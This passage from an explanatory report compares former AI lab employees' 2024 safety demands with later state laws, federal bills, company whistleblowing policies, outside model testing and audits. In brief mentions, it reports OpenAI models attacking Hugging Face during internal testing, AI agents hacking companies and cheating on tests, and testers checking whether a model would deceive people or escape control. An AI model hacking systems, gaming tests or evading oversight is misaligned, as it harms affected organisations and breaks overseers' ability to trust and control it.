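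The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September. Companies must now describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and report how much third parties were involved in evaluating each new model, but the law does not require companies to use them.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California was still considering SB 53. Accounts differ on whether the New York bill required an audit at that point. California's committee staff wrote in July that third-party audits were "arguably the most significant difference" between the two bills, but their footnote links to a version of the New York bill labelled "A", which may not be the one that passed. Their September comparison did not mention audits in New York. The NYU Stern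 Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), however, says that New York had "initially passed" a measure similar to the one Illinois later adopted.

Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to SB 53. The amendments, enacted in 2026, cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

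New York's amended law is still stricter than California's on incidents, which companies must report within 72 hours instead of 15 days, but it does not require an outside audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes Illinois as the only one of the three states that requires one.

New York had less need of a special whistleblower rule. Since January 2022, section 740 of the state's Labor Law has protected workers who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. It covers former employees and many independent contractors, but only if they report to a supervisor or a public body, not a newspaper.

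A researcher in New York who reported a dangerous but lawful AI model in 2024 would probably have had protection that a colleague in San Francisco lacked. The New York rule was already more than two years old when the former employees wrote their letter, so they were not responsible for it.

### Illinois requires an audit

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first U.S. law to require independent audits of frontier AI companies. The bill had passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to the blog anintent (2026), which cited NBC News. Varona (2026), in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*, reported that on the day of the House vote, Pritzker promised to sign it.

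The audit requirement applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it uses and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must follow the framework and review it every year.

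An auditor then checks whether the company has complied with the act and assesses its internal controls, the procedures it uses to make sure it complies. Levi and colleagues say the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.

A summary of the Illinois law by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, says the auditor may have no financial interest in the company, which would rule out owning shares in it. But the company still chooses the auditor and presumably pays the fee, so a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Helen Toner had proposed federal licences, which auditors could have lost for poor work. Illinois instead requires auditors to be competent and independent.

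The audit's value will depend on what the auditor can see. To judge internal controls, an auditor would need unpublished material such as test records, the safety team's advice and evidence of who approved a release. California's abandoned clause would have given auditors a broad right to such material. Without that right, an auditor could lack important material, like METR's testers, who never had the final version of GPT-4.

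The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report with a summary within 30 days of receiving it. It must also send the report to the state attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

For example, a company that first passes $500 million in revenue in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and have 90 days before the audit duty begins. If its framework promised a four-week test of whether its model can help with biological weapons, but managers stopped the test after one week, the auditor should find this in the records and report it as a deviation. Readers of the published copy could then learn about it, unless the company had grounds to redact that part.

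The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, or $3 million for a later one. For this company, $1 million would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The penalties are smaller than SB 1047's fines could have been, but they are easier to impose because a company can incur one just by failing to get an audit.

The audit and framework duties start on 1 January 2028, or later for companies that qualify later. The whistleblower rules start a year earlier, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They protect covered employees who disclose violations of the act and require large companies to provide an anonymous internal channel. Companies will have fewer Illinois duties to violate in 2027, so the protection may matter more once the frameworks are due.

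SB 315 does not require third-party testing, though companies must report how far outside evaluators were involved. Under the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, giving a model to outsiders mainly for research or evaluation does not count as deploying it. A company can therefore give testers early access without triggering the duties that come with a release.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. Trade groups criticised it over liability, the lack of standards and the effect on open-source work. Their point about standards is serious. The law requires auditors to follow accepted standards, but Miles Brundage and his colleagues had given even the best existing practice their lowest rating that January. The first auditors may write many of the standards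 themselves.

No former lab employee is publicly known to have played a leading part in the Illinois campaign. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, had been proposing audits for more than a year. In February 2025 he introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), which would have required a new risk assessment at least every 90 days and a yearly report from a "reputable third-party auditor". He later combined audits with child safety rules for chatbots in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

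### Two federal bills and the threat to state laws

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect workers who report dangers even when no law has been broken, and employers could not remove that protection by contract. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back, along with compensation and double back pay. The bill would help a fired worker much more than SB 53, which applies to fewer workers and offers weaker remedies.

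Grassley had cited the Right to Warn letter in his questions to OpenAI the year before, so the former employees have a stronger claim to influence over this bill than over any of the three state laws.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had questioned Saunders and Toner at the Senate hearing, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before releasing those systems, and could face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if they did not.

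This measure comes closest to the mandatory outside testing that Saunders had requested, with the government as the tester. But Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed licences and an independent oversight body in 2023, so Saunders's testimony did not give them the idea of federal oversight. It may have influenced the details or made the senators more determined.

Neither bill is known to have become law as of early December 2026. Both will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

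The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Congress could override the state laws, but no statute doing so is publicly known.

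Illinois passed its law despite what Levi and colleagues call the Trump administration's "strong opposition" to state regulation of AI developers. California's SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own, if the federal standard is at least as strict.

### Demands compared with laws

The table sets the former employees' demands against the three state laws and the two federal bills.

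| Demand | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois | Federal bills, not enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for reporting dangers that are legal | Yes, for staff who work on serious risks | Yes, under an older general law | Protects reports of violations of the act | Yes |
| Anonymous channel for concerns | Yes, inside large companies | No | Yes, inside large companies | No |
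| Protection for warning the public | No | No | No | No |
| Publication of safety rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside audit of the company | No, removed in September 2025 | No | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Government licences for auditors | No | No | No | No |
| Mandatory outside testing of models | No | No | No | Yes, by the government |

### Why the laws passed

In June 2024, committee staff quoted the Right to Warn letter on the opening page of their analysis of SB 1047. The analyses of SB 53 from April, July and September 2025 do not feature the former employees as prominently. The July analysis cites "AI 2027", a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote, in a footnote and lists his organisation, the AI Futures Project, among dozens of supporters. It does not mention his time at OpenAI or his letters.

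The letter's clearest documented link to SB 53 is indirect. The working group's report cites the letter, and legislators based the bill on the report. The group also used many other sources, so it might have recommended whistleblower protection without the letter.

Much of the evidence that persuaded the staff came from the AI companies. The staff quoted a Google statement that its model might soon provide significant help with cyberattacks, and an OpenAI statement that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. A year earlier, former employees had been among the few people warning about such risks from inside the industry, but by 2025 legislators could cite the companies' own publications.

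The staff said that SB 53 drew inspiration from the European Union's AI Act, as well as from SB 1047 and the working group. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the European law has companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, while SB 53 makes them publish a less detailed version.

Wiener's office credited the working group and said that the bill turned companies' voluntary commitments into law. It named no former lab employees, whom legislators had quoted earlier, but it did quote Stuart Russell, who had endorsed the 2024 letter and now complained that California put "fewer legal requirements on these companies than we do on sandwich shops".

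AI incidents do not explain the three laws well, because the most serious ones became public too late to influence them. Illinois legislators had voted on SB 315 by the end of May 2026, before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, from the Illinois Senate Democrats, quotes Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's Senate sponsor, as wanting safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

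The incidents changed what the sponsors asked for next. On 3 September 2026, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the companies to agree on a slower pace of development, with outsiders verifying that they kept to it. The sponsors cited reports of AI agents hacking companies and cheating on tests. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the statement as a response to the attack on Hugging Face. Neither document mentions the former employees.

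The Illinois audit probably owes more to SB 1047 than to the report of California's working group, which came out after Didech had introduced his first audit bill. He introduced it five months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and both bills used the term "safety and security protocol" for a company's safety rules. Former and current employees had campaigned for SB 1047, which may have helped keep its ideas alive. But an Assembly committee had added the mandatory audit, and the employees wrote little about audits in their letters. Toner argued for audits before the U.S. Senate only after the California legislature had passed SB 1047.

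The companies' positions may explain why the audit requirement survived in Illinois after failing in California. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, when Jason Kwon warned about a patchwork of state laws. By 2026 the main state laws were similar enough for Davis Wright Tremaine to call them a "de facto national compliance standard". Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that the three states made up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. For a company already preparing to comply with the first two laws, a third law with a yearly audit was a smaller burden than SB 1047 would have been.

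## What changed inside the companies

The June 2024 signatories asked for promises that companies could make without a new law, and some companies have since made some of these promises. Frontier AI companies have also let more outsiders test their models, although none of the three state laws requires it. Over the same period, several of these companies weakened other safety commitments.

### Contracts that ban criticism

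OpenAI's main change was to release most former staff from their non-disparagement agreements in May 2024, before the letter appeared. It did not release those with mutual agreements, which also stopped the company from criticising the employee.

Jason Kwon included the exception in his letter to five senators on 31 July 2024, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Altman left it out the next day, when he wrote that OpenAI had voided the terms for "current and former employees", as quoted in Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI still had the exception in November 2025, when it answered a survey published as *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

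Few former employees have said publicly that OpenAI released them from the agreements. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* counts five, and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. The low count is not evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, because people who are free to criticise a former employer may not want to.

OpenAI did not credit its critics. Its spokesperson apologised for changing the language so late and said the language "doesn't reflect our values", NBC Los Angeles reported. But according to AIWI, Kelsey Piper, who broke the story for Vox, said OpenAI contacted Daniel Kokotajlo within three hours of publication. The timing strengthens the case that his refusal to sign, and the press coverage of it, forced the change.

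Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, though it said it never tied them to vested equity. In July 2024, after people began discussing the terms online, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. He said anyone who had signed was free to disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

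Neel Nanda, who had signed the June letter, was one of the people affected. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, he wrote that he had accepted a cash payment as part of his agreement when he left Anthropic in 2022. After the online discussion began, he asked the company to release him from the agreement, and it did.

The date McCandlish gave is three days before the letter and nine days after OpenAI started releasing people, so the OpenAI affair is a more likely influence than the letter, though he did not say so. He asked people to keep up the pressure on Anthropic and other developers, which is closer to crediting critics than anything OpenAI said.

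By November 2025, Anthropic had told the Future of Life Institute that none of its agreements could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI and Google said that theirs restricted only public disclosure. Reviewers for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement".

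None of the three state AI laws bans these agreements outright, so former employees largely depend on each company keeping its word.

### Hotlines and whistleblowing policies

OpenAI's anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, is also older than the letter. OpenAI (2026) says it opened in April 2024, although Kwon told the senators it opened in March. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). OpenAI replaced the original three-page policy with a 13-page version in January 2026.

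In the newer policy, OpenAI (2026) treats "AI safety concerns" as a separate category that applies even if no one has broken a law. Its examples include gaps in testing and failures to follow the Preparedness Framework. The category covers Jacob Hilton's example of an employee who sees OpenAI break its own rules, but mainly by giving that employee more people to tell inside the company.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer learns that managers have cut a four-week safety test to one week. The engineer can report it through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI's Compliance team manages. The team consults subject experts and may conclude that the right people have already considered the decision, or it may pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI describes this process as "not considered a formal investigation". The report would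 lead to an investigation only if Compliance treated the shortened test as misconduct, which includes intentional violations of the company's safety policies.

OpenAI says it cannot see the data that would identify an anonymous caller. The 2024 signatories wanted anonymity that employees could verify, but employees still have only the company's assurance.

The engineer could also go to a government body without telling OpenAI first. The policy lists Congress, the SEC and the California attorney general among the options. It treats unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct, although an appendix notes that European law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI had claimed full protection for external disclosures. The survey question gave journalists and campaign groups as examples, but OpenAI's accompanying note mentioned only government agencies.

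OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the group sent its criticisms. AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. The group may have influenced the text, or OpenAI may have spotted the same problems on its own.

SB 53's influence is more certain, because OpenAI's policy cites the law. The law now requires the anonymous channel, but not publication of the policy. AIWI found that the policy left out some of the law's other requirements, such as monthly updates during an investigation and quarterly reports to directors, but noted that OpenAI might follow them in practice.

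Anthropic published a narrower whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. Reports go to the executive in charge of the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), outside research partners and evaluators also seem able to file reports. SB 53 does not protect these people, so Anthropic appears to have gone further than the law on this point.

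AIWI described Anthropic as the first company to publish its policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That description is generous, since Newsom had signed SB 53 less than three months earlier. AIWI had also been campaigning since July for companies to publish their policies, with support from former AI company employees. One company, which The Information did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

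The policies differ most in what they let people report. In the 2025 survey, xAI said its unpublished policy covered violations of the law, but it did not select the options for safety concerns or breaches of a company's own safety framework. An xAI employee worried about a dangerous but lawful model would therefore face much the same problem that the signatories described in 2024. Google said its policy covered all the listed concerns, including misleading statements about what a model can do, an option OpenAI did not select.

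The 2024 letter called for an anonymous way for employees to report to an independent expert organisation. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published policy provides one. OpenAI and Google both told the Future of Life Institute that staff could report to an "external/independent third party", but OpenAI does not name one in its policy.

AIWI has built a partial substitute called Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This may help an engineer decide whether a concern is serious, but the experts cannot inspect the company's records or make the company respond.

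Outsiders also can't easily check whether a company follows a written ban on retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denied. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show which account is true, and an employee deciding whether to use the hotline would have no better information.

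### Government testing

On 1 August 2024, Altman announced that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next major model. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed agreements with the institute later that month. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's agreement gave the institute access to new models before and after release for joint research and testing.

Neither company announced that the institute could delay or stop a release, so its role was much the same as its British counterpart's.

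Altman's announcement came ten days after five senators asked whether OpenAI would let government agencies test its next model. William Saunders did not call for mandatory outside testing in the Senate until September, so his testimony cannot have prompted the agreements. Companies had promised external testing in their 2023 commitments to the White House, and Altman had recommended it to the Senate in May of that year. He said nothing in August to suggest that former employees had influenced him.

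The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Testing continued under the new name, and OpenAI listed both CAISI and the British institute among its testers in 2026. The voluntary agreements outlasted the reporting duty in President Biden's executive order. That counts in favour of voluntary arrangements, although a company can still leave them.

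### What outside testers could do in 2026

The best comparison of recent outside testing comes from companies' survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. OpenAI's answers appear to be about GPT-5.5, since they link to its safety documentation.

| Release | Outside testers named | Deepest access before release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio | A version without filters or training to refuse harmful requests, plus its visible reasoning for testers who needed it |
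| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and others | The model with its safety filters off |
| Meta, latest flagship model | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI, Handshake AI, SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | A version without filters or training to refuse harmful requests |

Each firm usually examined one kind of danger. Irregular tested cybersecurity for Meta, while Apollo Research looked for signs that Meta's model might deceive people or escape their control. Anthropic told the institute that the British government's testers had examined Claude Opus 4.7 for cyber risks, and pointed to its own documents for the rest.

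Testers had better access than METR had described in 2024. A version that does not refuse harmful requests shows what someone might get from the model after breaking its safeguards. But none of the three companies selected the survey's two deeper levels of access, which were fine-tuning the model and working directly with its weights or internal activity. METR had named the lack of fine-tuning as one of the limits on its work with GPT-4.

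Testers also had little time. Two of the companies said a tester's longest continuous access was between two and three weeks. All three limited how much testers could use the model, though the limits were higher than for ordinary customers.

OpenAI has loosened its control over what testers may publish. METR had no right to publish its findings on GPT-4, but by 2026 it could publish a report on its pre-release testing after OpenAI had reviewed it. METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. OpenAI must still approve anything testers publish based on pre-release access, and it has the final say over its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. Some results never become public, partly because the government testers prefer to keep them private.

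Google kept tighter control by publishing its own high-level summaries of the testers' findings and deciding what went into them. Readers could compare Google's account of Gemini 3.1 Pro with a report by the testers only if they had published one separately.

Google also pays its testers. It said it checked their independence and never made payment depend on their conclusions. OpenAI told the institute that it had no financial ties to METR or the two government bodies, but its statement did not include Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio. A paid test can still be honest, but the tester may want the company to hire it again. Illinois will have the same problem with its auditors.

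OpenAI said outside testers finished their work after the model was already in broad use inside the company. That timing matters more since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. Outside testing done only when a model is about to go on sale can come too late to prevent that kind of accident.

None of these companies credited former employees for the testing, and OpenAI had used outside testers before GPT-4's release in 2023. Companies now have to account for more of what they do. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for company staff, describes rules on model evaluation and incident reporting in California and the European Union. But California's SB 53 does not require companies to use outside testers.

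### Audits and the October 2026 firings

Companies have done much less to let outsiders audit the company itself. Anthropic has made the strongest written commitment. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promises to publish "Risk Reports" explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, and says it will "aim to subject" these reports to review by independent outsiders. Reviewers could challenge the company's reasoning, but they could not tell from the report alone whether managers had followed the safety rules.

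In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits. The institute recommended that Google establish an independent audit and that Meta create a way to audit its safety framework. No frontier AI company has announced a completed outside audit that covers all its safety rules and how well it follows them.

After leaving OpenAI, Miles Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of frontier AI companies and works on the standards and incentives that auditors would need. For example, in January 2026 Brundage and his colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, which would let a company, a customer or a legislator specify how thorough an audit should be. Without such levels, "audit" could mean anything from a reading of public documents to deep access inside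 the company.

This work answers one of the better objections to mandatory audits, the lack of agreed standards. But standards will help only if companies give auditors access, which AVERI has no power to force them to do.

In September 2026 the companies seemed to be moving toward external oversight. Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). About two weeks later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments was to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which suggests that breaking them carries no legal penalty. A company could also meet the commitment to outside review by having an evaluator test its models, without ever opening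 its records to an auditor.

Two days after Brockman signed, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, citing a Wall Street Journal story). Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.

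OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers over a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers accused it of putting corporate interests above safety and denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

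The public evidence does not show who is right. Koch and his co-authors support AI whistleblowers and sided with the researchers, but they are right that OpenAI repeated its accusation without publishing evidence. OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish without revealing the confidential information. An auditor with access to the company's records could examine both accounts.

Joshua Achiam had argued in 2024 that disclosures would damage trust inside a company, but the firings also create a problem for outside evaluators, who need employees to tell them which records exist and what went wrong. Employees will be less forthcoming if they fear losing their jobs for saying too much. SB 53 would not fix this, because it does not protect reports to private safety organisations.

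### Weaker commitments

The former employees' best-known example of rushed testing was GPT-4o. Press Herald reported that an OpenAI representative acknowledged the company had "squeezed" the tests into a week, though OpenAI denied cutting corners. Some outside testers had two to three weeks in 2026, but that figure measures an outside tester's access, while the GPT-4o figure measures OpenAI's own testing. The difference therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has slowed down. No company publishes a consistent record of how long its tests take, so outsiders cannot follow the trend.

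Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their promises to pause, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute. A company that makes such a promise commits to stop developing or releasing a model that reaches a stated level of danger until it has adequate safeguards. The reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts and urged Anthropic to reverse the change it made in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

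These reviewers are not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long demanded aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. They included Stuart Russell, who endorsed the June 2024 letter, and the founder of Encode, which sponsored SB 53. The panel's grades are open to dispute, but anyone can compare the old and new versions of the companies' policies.

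Some companies explained the change by pointing to their competitors. In a 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning, which may well be right, is that a careful company that stops alone loses its lead to a careless one without making the public safer. But the new terms allow a company to set aside a promise to pause when rivals are pressing ahead, which is when the promise matters most.

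David Evan Harris had made a similar point about competition to the Senate in 2024, but he used it to argue for a law that would bind every company. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. An American law could not meet that condition, though it could prevent American companies from undercutting each other.

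SB 53 does not prevent such retreats either, because each company writes its own safety rules and can replace them with weaker ones.
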